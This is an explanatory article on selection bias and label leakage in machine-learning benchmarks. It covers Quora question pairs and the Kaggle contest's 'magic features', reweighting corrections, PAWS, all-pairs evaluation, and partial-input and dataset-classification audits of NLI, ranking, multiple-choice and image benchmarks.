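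| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always gives the same answer) | 50.00% |
| Frequency of the first question | 65.90% |
| Frequency of the second question | 69.84% |
| Both frequencies | 74.75% |
| Number of shared partners | 79.66% |
| All three leakage features | 79.63% |
| Fifteen simple measures of the text, such as shared words | 68.20% |
| The full text, read by a neural network (an LSTM) | 82.58% |

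Adding the two frequencies to the number of shared partners did not improve accuracy. More elaborate descriptions of each pair's position in the graph raised it only to 80.47%.

The benchmark is a poor test of reading, because a system that can't read the questions can score nearly 80%. However, the small gap between 79.63% and 82.58% does not show that the neural network got its score from the skew. The network could have reached 82.58% by using the text of the questions, and been right on different pairs from the forest.

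The forest would also be of no use to Quora, because its features come from the list of pairs, including the unlabelled test pairs. A newly posted question is not in that list, so it has no partners to count.

### How contestants used the features

Contestants found these features two years before Zhang and colleagues' paper. In 2017 Quora ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, with the released pairs as training data. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source code, lists 3,396 teams. Guts (2017), in *Paraphrase Detection in NLP*, counts 404,290 training pairs and 2,345,796 test pairs. Many of the test pairs were computer-generated decoys. According to Kaggle's data description, reproduced by the workflow site NodePit, Kaggle added them to discourage cheating and did not score them.

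The decoys did not stop contestants from counting. shubh24 (2017), who finished in the top 12%, built a graph from both the training and test pairs, which was possible because the counts need no labels. He recalls heated arguments over whether those who had found such "magic features" should publish them to make the contest fairer. InData Labs' *How to Win Kaggle Competition Based on an NLP Task* (2017) describes an entry that won a silver medal. The entry's neural network had one input for each question and an unusual third input for hand-made features, which the team added because the magic features were so strong. Guts's slides list "Leaks" among the inputs to his final model, alongside linguistic and topic features.

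The contestants were behaving sensibly, since the prize went to the entry with the lowest error on Kaggle's test set. But InData Labs warned that the winning entries would not apply in real life if the dataset's structure was not typical of Quora as a whole.

The contest data also had a label shift. Contestants worked out the share of duplicates in the hidden test labels by submitting the same prediction for every pair. Kaggle scored entries by log loss, which penalises confident wrong answers most heavily. If a share r of the pairs are duplicates and a contestant predicts a probability c for all of them, the score is

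−[r ln c + (1 − r) ln(1 − c)]

The contestant knows c and the score, so they can solve for r. For example, a score of 0.55 for a constant prediction of 0.37 would give r ≈ 0.165. According to shubh24, the estimates were 16–17%, less than half the share in the training data. Contestants then corrected for the shift by rescaling their predictions or repeating non-duplicates in the training data.

Even Quora's question ID numbers leaked information about the label. In the training data, the share of duplicates fell as the ID numbers rose. Contestants guessed that higher numbers belonged to newer questions and that Quora had become better at preventing duplicates over time. The test set didn't include the ID numbers, so some contestants reconstructed them.

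### Are four of the six datasets biased?

Zhang and colleagues ran the same experiment on five other datasets of sentence pairs and concluded that four of the six suffer "significantly" from selection bias: Quora's pairs, ByteDance (from a Kaggle contest on fake news), SNLI and one version of SICK.

SNLI and MultiNLI are tests of inference, in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. MSRP is Microsoft's collection of paraphrases from news articles. Each pair in SICK has two labels, one for inference and one for similarity.

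| Dataset | Most frequent label | Three leakage features | More graph features | LSTM reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 50.0% | 79.6% | 80.5% | 82.6% |
| ByteDance | 68.6% | 78.2% | 85.7% | 86.5% |
| SICK, similarity | 50.3% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 70.2% |
| SNLI | 33.7% | 36.6% | 39.1% | 77.6% |
| MSRP | 66.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% | 70.6% |
| SICK, inference | 56.7% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 71.3% |
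| MultiNLI, same genres as training | 35.6% | 32.1% | 32.7% | 66.9% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 36.5% | 31.1% | 33.8% | 66.9% |

The evidence of selection bias is as strong for ByteDance as for Quora. With the fuller set of graph features, a classifier that uses none of the text scores within a point of the LSTM.

For SNLI the claim is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues list the gain from the leakage features as 8.61%, but that is relative to the baseline, and in percentage points it is 2.9. With 10,000 test pairs, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of that size, so the leak is probably real. It is also tiny beside the 44 points by which the LSTM beats the baseline. The likely cause is the way SNLI's makers collected sentences. They showed workers a description of a scene and asked for one new sentence for each label, and some workers reused the same sentence for many scenes. The more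 often a sentence recurs, the more likely its label is "entailment", meaning that it follows from the description. (SNLI has a larger problem, which is that a classifier can often guess the label from one of the two sentences alone.)

The MultiNLI results don't suggest that such leaks are widespread. On both MultiNLI test sets, the leakage classifier did worse than always giving the same answer, presumably because it had fitted chance patterns in the training pairs.

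The two SICK rows use the same sentences, but the leakage features gain 5 points on the similarity labels and nothing on the inference labels. The way people pair sentences therefore creates a leak only if the label varies with the pairing, so each set of labels needs its own audit.

Zhang and colleagues report no significance tests, and "four out of six" counts a gain of 3 points the same as a gain of 30. A fairer summary is that two datasets have severe leakage, two have slight leakage, and two have little or none.

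### What a network absorbs from the text alone

A contestant who feeds question counts to a model is deliberately exploiting the skew. Most researchers who use Quora's pairs give their models only the text, and it isn't obvious that a model could learn the skew from the text alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with a Siamese LSTM, which encodes the two questions separately with the same network and then compares the results. After training it on Quora's pairs, they had it score each of the 517,970 distinct questions in the training set paired with itself. These pairs are all duplicates by definition, so a model that had learned to compare meanings should have given them all about the same high score.

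The network classified about 10.5% of them as non-duplicates. The scores also depended on how often a question occurred in the dataset, and were lowest for questions that occurred once. The network was not given these frequencies, so it had apparently learned to recognise rare types of question, or had memorised particular questions, and had associated them with the label "not duplicate".

Rare questions may also be harder to encode, for instance because they contain unusual words or misspellings, and this could lower their scores regardless of how the data was sampled. However, retraining with weights that counteract the skew made the scores less dependent on frequency and cut the error rate to 7.4%. This suggests the skew is at least part of the cause.

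Later networks make this mistake less often. Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), in *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic*, repeated the test with BERT, a Google language model trained on a large body of text and then adapted to Quora's pairs. BERT rejected 2.4% of identical pairs, and a successor, RoBERTa, rejected fewer than 1%. However, for 30.5% of the paraphrase pairs tested, BERT judged a question to be closer to its paraphrase than to an exact copy of itself. Chen and colleagues attributed these failures mainly to BERT's design, which reads the two questions as one sequence and can give a different answer if their order changes. They did not break the errors down by frequency, so the experiment does not show how much of the skew BERT had learned. Adding identical pairs to the training data removed every error on such pairs, which shows that a model can easily pass this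 test without losing the underlying bias.

### Weights that make the features uninformative

Quora's selection of question pairs depended on the label as well as the questions. Zadrozny showed that this kind of selection bias has no general correction, so Zhang and colleagues defined an imaginary population in which the leakage features carry no information about the label, instead of trying to recover the true population of question pairs. They then worked out weights that make the dataset resemble the imaginary population.

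Let x be the text of a pair, y its label (1 for a duplicate) and l its leakage features. Imagine that Quora drew pairs from this leakage-neutral population one at a time, and that before each draw it had decided whether it wanted a duplicate (t = 1) or a non-duplicate (t = 0). It kept the pair if the label matched its wish and threw it away otherwise. Two assumptions complete the model:

P(y | l) = P(y)

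P(t | x, y, l) = P(t | l)

The first assumption is that the features do not predict the label in the neutral population. The second is that the features capture everything that influenced what Quora wanted.

Write π for the share of duplicates in the neutral population, and p for the probability that Quora wanted a duplicate, given features l. A duplicate with those features survives with probability p and a non-duplicate with probability 1 − p. The share of duplicates among the surviving pairs, q, is then

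q = πp / [πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)]

An analyst can estimate q from the dataset and choose π, so the unknown is p. Solving for it gives

p = (1 − π)q / [(1 − π)q + π(1 − q)]

Each duplicate gets a weight of 1/p and each non-duplicate a weight of 1/(1 − p). The weights undo the selection for the same reason as in Zadrozny's theorem.

If π is one half, p equals q. Suppose that 90% of the pairs with a given combination of features are duplicates. Each duplicate then gets a weight of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 and each non-duplicate a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. Among 100 such pairs, the 90 duplicates have a total weight of 100, and so do the 10 non-duplicates. A classifier that uses only these features can therefore no longer do better than chance on these pairs.

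Zhang and colleagues split the data into 100 parts and estimated q for each part with random forests trained on the other 99. They chose π to preserve the dataset's overall balance of labels, and scaled the weights to average 1. The weights varied so much that multiplying each pair's loss by its weight would have made training unstable, so they instead drew training pairs with probability proportional to weight.

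### The ranking reverses

They trained the Siamese LSTM without weights (the biased model) and with weights (the debiased model), then scored both models on Quora's test pairs with and without weights. Each model's figures are averages over ten training runs.

| Test | Most frequent label | Leakage features only | Biased model | Debiased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 50.00% | 79.63% | 83.97% | 82.90% |
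| Weighted accuracy | 51.62% | 54.40% | 78.76% | 80.11% |

The biased model leads by 1.1 points on the ordinary test but trails by 1.35 on the weighted one, so anyone choosing between the models by ordinary validation would pick the biased one.

The weights also cut the leakage classifier's lead over a constant answer from nearly 30 points to under 3. Some leakage remains because the estimates of p are imperfect.

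This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the weighted test uses the same kind of weights as the debiased model's training. That gives the debiased model an advantage, much as the biased model had one on the ordinary test. Deciding which test is more accurate requires data that neither set of weights has affected, and Zhang and colleagues used three such datasets.

| | Biased model | Debiased model |
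|---|---|---|
| Questions paired with themselves | 89.46% | 92.62% |
| MSRP | 51.94% | 56.77% |
| SICK, similarity | 64.95% | 66.05% |

The debiased model scores higher on all three, which is consistent with better generalisation. But about two thirds of MSRP's pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "duplicate" would score about 67%. Both models score too far below that to be usable, and the improvement from 52% to 57% shows at most that the debiased model is less inaccurate than the other.

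A model that tended to answer "duplicate" would also score higher on the first two sets, since every pair in one is a duplicate and most pairs in the other are. Zhang and colleagues kept the balance of labels fixed in training to guard against this, but they do not report how often each model gave each answer. SICK is the cleanest comparison because they divided its pairs about equally between the two labels, and the gain there is 1.1 points.

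### How far to trust the weights

The weights ranged from 0.51 to 4,953. If the heaviest pair had been in the 10,000-pair test set, among others of average weight, it would have carried about a third of the total weight, and getting that one pair right or wrong would have changed a model's score by 33 points. The largest weight is about 9,700 times the smallest, and no unscaled weight can be less than 1, so the heaviest pair must have had a p or 1 − p of at most one in 9,700. No classifier can estimate so small a probability well from data of this size. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that small errors in p can change such weights greatly, but they do not report capping or flattening the weights, or a margin of error for the weighted scores.

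Wrong labels make this worse. In a group of pairs that are nearly all duplicates, a true duplicate mislabelled as a non-duplicate looks like a rare exception and gets a large weight. If half of the 10 exceptions in the worked example were errors, a quarter of that group's total weight would go to mislabelled pairs. An outside reviewer disagreed with about one label in six, so this is a serious possibility.

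The assumptions are also hard to check. Popular subjects probably do attract more duplicates on Quora, so a question's frequency may be a legitimate clue to the label, which the weights remove. Quora also drew its pairs from at least two sources and applied several clean-up rules, so three counts are unlikely to capture everything that influenced its choices. Zhang and colleagues state that they cannot tell how far their assumptions hold for Quora's data, or how the neutral population relates to the real one. They had no sample of Quora's actual traffic for comparison. They ask the makers of future datasets to publish their sampling procedures, and perhaps official weights, which would remove much of the guesswork.

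The experiments therefore provide much stronger evidence that the leak exists than that the correction works. The 79.63% accuracy was measured directly on the released data, so it does not depend on assumptions about how Quora sampled the question pairs.

### GLUE and the pairs with the same words

By 2019 Quora's pairs were part of a standard benchmark, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which combined nine existing tasks into a single test of English understanding with an average score and a public leaderboard. The Quora task had 364,000 pairs for training and 391,000 for testing. The test labels stayed private, and the GLUE team noticed that the share of duplicates differed between the training and test sets. Researchers still evaluate new training methods on this task, as in *ElaLoRA* (2025) and *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025).

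The same data is also skewed in its wording. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found only about 1,000 pairs in which both questions contain exactly the same words in a different order, and 80% of these were duplicates. A model trained on such data can do well by ignoring word order and treating shared words as a sign of duplication. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022) later found finer patterns of this type. For example, when the two questions open with different question words, such as "why" and "how", about 71% of the pairs are non-duplicates.

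Word overlap is a property of the questions' content, so it isn't a leakage feature, and it is related to their meaning. But how well it predicts the label depends on which non-duplicate pairs Quora happened to include.

To supply the missing cases, Zhang, Baldridge and He wrote a program that swaps words of the same type within a question and keeps the result if a language model scores it as fluent. For example, it turns "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" People corrected the sentences, and five raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. The experiments used only pairs on which at least four raters agreed. The Quora part of the resulting dataset, PAWS, has 12,665 pairs, of which 31.3% are paraphrases.

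BERT, trained on Quora's pairs, scored 90.5% on Quora's test set and 33.5% on PAWS. Calling every PAWS pair a duplicate would give a score close to the second figure. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports nearly the same gap, 91.3% against 32.2%. When Zhang, Baldridge and He added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT's score on PAWS rose to 85.0% and its score on Quora's test set stayed at 90.5%. A bag-of-words model, which cannot represent word order, gained only a point on PAWS.

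Two versions of BERT both scored 90.5% on Quora's test set, even though they differed by more than 50 points in their ability to handle word order. PAWS is no more representative of what people ask, because a program composed its pairs to be difficult. The score of 33.5% measures performance on such pairs, and real questions that differ only in word order may be rare.

### When every possible pair counts

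To find duplicates of a new question, Quora's software has to compare it with every question already on the site, and nearly all of those pairs are unrelated. In the most thorough later analysis, *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020) therefore tested models on all the pairs that can be formed from a set of Quora's questions.

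They first divided the questions so that any two Quora had paired fell into the same part. This is stricter than the usual split, where the same question can appear in both a training pair and a test pair. Their RoBERTa model scored 91.5% on the usual GLUE split and 84.4% on the stricter one. Some of that drop may come from the smaller training set or the different balance of labels, but it suggests that the model had benefited from seeing some of the test questions in training.

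The test questions formed about 8.5 billion pairs. Mussmann and colleagues counted a pair as a duplicate if Quora's labels linked the two questions, directly or through a chain of other duplicates, and as a non-duplicate otherwise. About one pair in 190,000 was a duplicate. At that ratio, a model that wrongly flags one non-duplicate in 1,000 raises about 190 false alarms for each real duplicate, so the researchers measured precision, the share of flagged pairs that are actually duplicates.

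| Model | Accuracy on Quora's own type of pairs | Average precision on all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.5% | 2.4% |
| XLNet | 83.0% | 1.4% |
| RoBERTa | 84.4% | 2.0% |
| ALBERT | 79.6% | 1.9% |

Average precision measures how well a model ranks true duplicates above other pairs, with 100% for a perfect ranking. Even with the threshold set so high that a model finds only a fifth of the duplicates, at least 96% of the pairs it flags are not duplicates. Some of these mistakes are bizarre. One model matched a question about seasonal affective disorder with one about puberty.

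Quora's annotators never saw most of these pairs, so the assumed labels could have exaggerated the failure. Mussmann and colleagues therefore checked by hand 100 apparent false positives from the model that did best in development. The model was wrong on 72% of the checked pairs with similar questions and 92% of the others. Correcting for the wrongly assumed labels raised its estimated precision only from 8.2% to 9.5%.

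The models failed because Quora had filled its dataset with non-duplicates on related topics, so they had seen almost no pairs of unrelated questions and had not learned to reject them. Testing on all pairs removes the frequency leak, since every question then occurs equally often. But Mussmann and colleagues point out that reweighting the original data, as Zhang and colleagues did, can't supply types of pair that the data lack. These pairs had a selection probability near zero, so the dataset contained few or none to reweight.

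To choose better pairs to label, they started from the most similar questions, then repeatedly trained a model and requested labels for the pairs with the least certain predictions. They simulated the labelling with the assumed labels. With slightly fewer labelled pairs than the original training set, average precision reached 32.5%. Part of the gain came from switching to a model that encodes each question separately, which reached 15.4% when trained on Quora's original pairs.

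The share of duplicates depends largely on which pairs a dataset includes. Chen and colleagues added the pairs that Quora's existing labels imply. For example, if A matches B and B matches C, they marked A and C as duplicates. This raised the share of duplicates in the test set from 37% to 60%. Mussmann and colleagues used the same released questions and got a share of one in 190,000.

Which figure is relevant depends on how the model is used. If a company uses a fast search to shortlist ten similar questions and the model only judges those ten, the company needs to know the model's accuracy on shortlisted pairs. Quora's related questions may resemble such a shortlist fairly well. If the model searches the whole site, the company needs the result for all pairs, and the 84% accuracy on Quora's selection did not indicate how low that result would be.

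## Audits of other datasets

Zhang and colleagues exposed the leak in Quora's pairs by hiding the text from a classifier and measuring how well it still performed. Researchers had already run this kind of test, called a partial-input baseline, on other datasets, and they now run it on benchmarks for the newest language models. In a second kind of audit, researchers train a classifier to identify which dataset an item came from. Neither audit needs a sample of the target population, which makes both easier to run but limits what researchers can prove with them.

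### Guessing the label from half the input

To run a partial-input baseline, an auditor picks a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to determine the answer, such as one sentence of a pair. The auditor trains a classifier on that part alone and compares its accuracy on held-out items with the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label. If the classifier does clearly better, something in that part predicts the label.

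Each item in the inference datasets SNLI and MultiNLI is a pair of sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis. In a classic study, *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, although the most frequent label covers only 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, while the most frequent label covers about 35%.

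The clues came from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. To contradict a caption, workers often wrote "nobody" or "no", or described the people in it as sleeping. To write a hypothesis that followed from the caption, they replaced "dog" with "animal". For the neutral label, which covers everything else, they tended to add a purpose or a cause, which made those sentences longer. The single example in SNLI's guidelines contained some of these patterns and probably encouraged them.

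Gururangan and colleagues describe the fault as a skewed sample, with too many contradictions and entailments of certain kinds. The individual sentences are not wrong. They also warn that deleting examples that give away their label can create new giveaways. If a dataset's makers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would then indicate one of the other two labels.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) applied the hypothesis-only test to ten datasets. On six of them, the hypothesis-only model beat a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label. The table shows two datasets for each way of obtaining hypotheses.

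| Source of the hypotheses | Dataset | Most frequent label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers wrote them | SNLI | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| | MultiNLI | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| People labelled ready-made pairs | SciTail | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| | SICK | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Software converted an older dataset | SPR | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| | DPR | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The gains are largest where workers wrote the sentences, but SPR is an exception. A hypothesis-only model scored higher on SPR than the best published result for models that saw both sentences, which was 80.6%. One of SPR's hypotheses is "The judge was aware of the dismissing", which is likely to be true whatever the premise, because people are usually aware of what they do. Some of SPR's predictability may therefore come from ordinary knowledge of the world, which a partial-input baseline can't distinguish from artefacts of data collection.

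### A search ranking that works backwards

LETOR is a group of datasets, released in 2007, for testing programs that learn to rank search results. For each search topic, it contains a selection of documents, each with a relevance label and a set of numerical features. One feature is the document's BM25 score, a well-established measure of how well a document matches a query, so ranking by BM25 alone should work reasonably well.

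Minka and Robertson (2008), in *Selection bias in the LETOR datasets*, found that BM25 works far better in reverse on one of the datasets, TDT2003. When documents were ranked from lowest to highest BM25 score, the top result was relevant for 52% of test topics. The figure was 12% for the usual BM25 order, and 42% and 26% for the two trained rankers supplied with LETOR as baselines.

LETOR's document selection explains this result. For each topic, the dataset includes the 1,000 documents with the highest BM25 scores, relevant or not, plus any other document that assessors judged relevant. A document ranked below 1,000th could therefore enter only if it was relevant. Of the 50 test topics, 26 had at least one such addition, which exactly matches the reversed order's 52%. On a sister dataset, TDT2004, only 14 of 75 topics had one, and the reversed order did worse than the normal one (19% against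 31%).

Here selection depended on the input and the label together, and irrelevant documents with low scores had no chance of being selected, so weighting could not correct for their absence. Minka and Robertson's simplest fix is to drop the added documents. The reversed ranking then has no relevant documents in its first five results, but the benchmark measures only how well a program reorders BM25's results. They also suggest testing on the full document collection, since only training needs a small one.

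The crude rule of always naming the last step succeeds on some current benchmarks for identifying the step at which an AI agent's run went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replaying the runs can verify a decisive step for only 11.1% of the failures in one such benchmark, τ-bench. Where few failures have such a step, the labelled step is almost always the point at which the agent gave up, so the rule is almost always right.

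### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Nobody now judges a leading model by SNLI, but the same test gives similar results on benchmarks that developers still use. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They trained it on a benchmark's training set where there was one, and otherwise on half the test items, keeping the other half for testing.

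| Benchmark | Subject | Random guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Many academic subjects | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level knowledge | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 25% | 93% |
| MMMU-Pro | University questions with images | 10% | 51% |

Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong options written by language models make the right answer easier to pick out. MMLU-Pro includes extra wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, which raise the number of options from four to ten. This should have made guessing harder, but the classifier's accuracy rose slightly, presumably because the machine-written options differ in style from the rest.

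Two of these benchmarks are repaired versions of older ones. In the original TruthfulQA, a model could do well by picking the odd one out of several options, so the repaired version has only two. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag chosen to reduce known faults, and models prompted with only the options do worse on it than on HellaSwag. But the trained classifier scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%), so the repair left other patterns that a classifier could learn.

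### Image questions without the image

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images or videos. The models kept on average 70–80% of their normal scores and often described images they had not been shown.

The share of a model's score that remains without images overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a test on microscope images with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its score. Random guessing would give 20%. Subtracting that from both scores leaves 41.5 points with images and 23.8 without, so GPT-5.1 kept 57% of its above-chance score, which is still high for a test of image understanding.

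Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every leading image model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Like the random forest on Quora's pairs, it would be useless in practice, because it cannot process the X-rays.

They also tried to clean three benchmarks by removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 23% of MicroVQA and changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks. But three models guessing at random among five options would remove about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), even if none were flawed. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions, below the score expected from random guessing, probably because the cleaning had kept questions whose wording points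 to a wrong answer. Keeping only items that chosen models get wrong is known as adversarial filtering, and it introduces its own bias.

A test without images also can't distinguish answers a model already knew from answers it could learn from the benchmark's patterns. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They split a test set into five parts, fine-tune a text-only model on the questions and answers in four parts, and score it on the fifth, repeating this until they have scored every question. They then subtract the model's score before fine-tuning.

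| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (objects and distances in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen to need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench were generated from templates, and their answers fall into patterns. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 cases that include them. MMMU has few such patterns, but GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, probably relying mostly on knowledge from its training.

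Benchmarks can avoid this problem. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra passed only 4 of 522 visual tasks on all three attempts when it was not given the pictures and videos. It passed 67 at least once, mostly through lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers.

### Naming the dataset

Some benchmarks include questions that cannot be answered from the image, to test whether a model will decline to answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines one whose makers created these questions by pairing text with random images from other sources. Given only the images from one answerable and one unanswerable item, a classifier could identify the unanswerable one about 84% of the time. It could do so by recognising which source an image came from.

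Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, audited twelve image datasets by checking whether a classifier could tell which one an image came from. They trained it on 1,000 images from each dataset and tested it on new images. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. A classifier given only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

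Torralba and Efros (2011) trained classifiers to find images containing cars on each of six datasets and tested each classifier on all six. Average precision was 53.4% on the dataset a classifier was trained on and 27.5% on the others. Such drops depend on how difficult each dataset is as well as how it is skewed. A classifier trained on ImageNet to find images containing people scored higher, on average, on the other datasets than on ImageNet, because two of them were very easy.

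Torralba and Efros suggest four causes, of which all but the third are selection bias in the broad sense:

- **Selection bias**, in their narrower sense, is a preference for certain kinds of image, such as street scenes or the results of keyword searches.
- **Capture bias** comes from photographers framing things alike. In an image search for "mug", almost every handle pointed right.
- **Label bias** arises when annotators use different names for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn".
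- **Negative-set bias** arises when the images without the object represent the rest of the world badly.

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) examined whether a dataset's negative examples are varied enough to represent what lies outside a category. It tested car detectors on pictures of cars from the dataset they were trained on, mixed with pictures without cars from all six datasets in the study. Detectors trained on three of the datasets lost 16–20% of the average precision they had when all the test pictures came from their own dataset, while ImageNet's detector lost nothing. Quora's dataset of question pairs has the same weakness, since its non-duplicates are mostly questions on related topics.

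Neural networks can also tell much larger datasets apart. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network on a million images from each of three web-scale collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. It correctly identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

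Liu and He ruled out two other explanations for the accuracy: traces of file compression, and a method that finds differences where there are none. The classifier still reached 68.4% accuracy when they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, which destroys most compression traces. When they divided one collection at random into three, accuracy on new images fell to chance. The lowest accuracy for any three collections, 62.8%, came from a group in which two, DataComp and LAION, drew on the same web crawl.

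The text used to train language models goes through similar selection. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a corpus made by filtering pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, by web address, language, repetition and quality, then removing near-duplicates. Different filters would produce a different corpus from the same pages. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) extends the study of the traces that filtering leaves to text corpora and the models trained on them.

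If a classifier can tell two datasets apart, they come from different distributions, so at most one of them can be a fair sample of any given target population. The test doesn't show which one, and both may be fair samples of different populations. YFCC, for example, could represent Flickr well and still look unlike the rest of the web. Failure to tell the datasets apart is weak evidence that either is representative, because they can share a skew. The classifier's accuracy is also a poor measure of how far scores would change. It may rely on white backgrounds, for instance, which might make no difference to recognising a shoe. The test is much more useful if one of the datasets is a random sample of the target population, because the classifier can then be used to estimate selection probabilities, as Zadrozny proposed.

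### Strong and weak baselines

A strong partial-input baseline proves that a shortcut exists, but not that a particular model uses it. Gururangan and colleagues argued that the language inference models of 2018 did rely on such shortcuts. They divided SNLI's test set into items that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and items that it got wrong. The best model they tested scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap suggests that the model relied on the shortcut, but the second group may also be harder for other reasons, such as unusual wording.

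A more direct test changes the part of the input withheld from the baseline. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took items that a partial-input baseline labelled correctly and rewrote the context so that a different label became right. A model relying on the hypothesis alone would have kept its old answer. The models they tested still used the context, even though their training data contained many cues that gave away the label. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the converse test to language models that look for errors in an agent's run, moving a cue while leaving the error where it was, so that any change in the answer is caused by the cue.

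A dataset can contain artefacts even when a partial-input baseline performs poorly on it. Suppose a label depends on whether exactly one of two sentences contains the word "red", and each sentence contains it half the time, independently of the other. Neither sentence alone helps to predict the label, but a model that sees both can predict it without understanding them. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows a natural case in SNLI. "A boy is crying" and similar hypotheses occur with more than one label, but in the paper's examples the label is "contradiction" whenever the premise mentions a camera, usually because the child is smiling at it. A hypothesis-only classifier would miss this pattern.

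The result also depends on how hard the auditor tries. Before training, Brown and colleagues' text-only model scored close to chance on MMStar and on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Training raised its scores by 5.4 and 13.6 points respectively. The wording of the prompt matters too. GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they simply left the image out.

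### Models that never trained on the benchmark

Most of the strongest baselines come from classifiers trained on a benchmark's own items. Developers usually test a general language model without such training, so it has not learned that the answer in VSI-Bench is often "2", but it can still exploit some patterns. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%, Chandak and colleagues' model saw only the answer options and scored 41% with training on the benchmark and 23% without it. By that measure, roughly two fifths of the trained model's advantage over guessing did not depend on that training.

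In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve language models only the answer options from three benchmarks. All twelve scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The models sometimes used shallow tricks in their written reasoning. One correctly chose a car engine because the other three options belonged in a kitchen, and it failed when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove.

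More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then answered correctly, and 9% if it answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues conclude that answering correctly without the question isn't always a flaw, since a model can do so using the knowledge the test is meant to measure. They couldn't rule out that models had seen some of the questions in training, although no guess matched the original wording exactly. This defence is much weaker for a benchmark meant to test whether a model reads an X-ray, because a model can know what X-rays usually show without looking at the one it is asked about.

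A model can also learn a benchmark's patterns from similar data, without training on the test items. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions that applied VSI-Bench's templates to other scenes. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points when it was tested with the video and by 18.8 points when it was tested without it. A developer who saw only the first figure would probably attribute the gain to better spatial reasoning. In Asadi and colleagues' tests, naming the benchmark in the prompt raised accuracy, which suggests that models had learned something about it from public copies.

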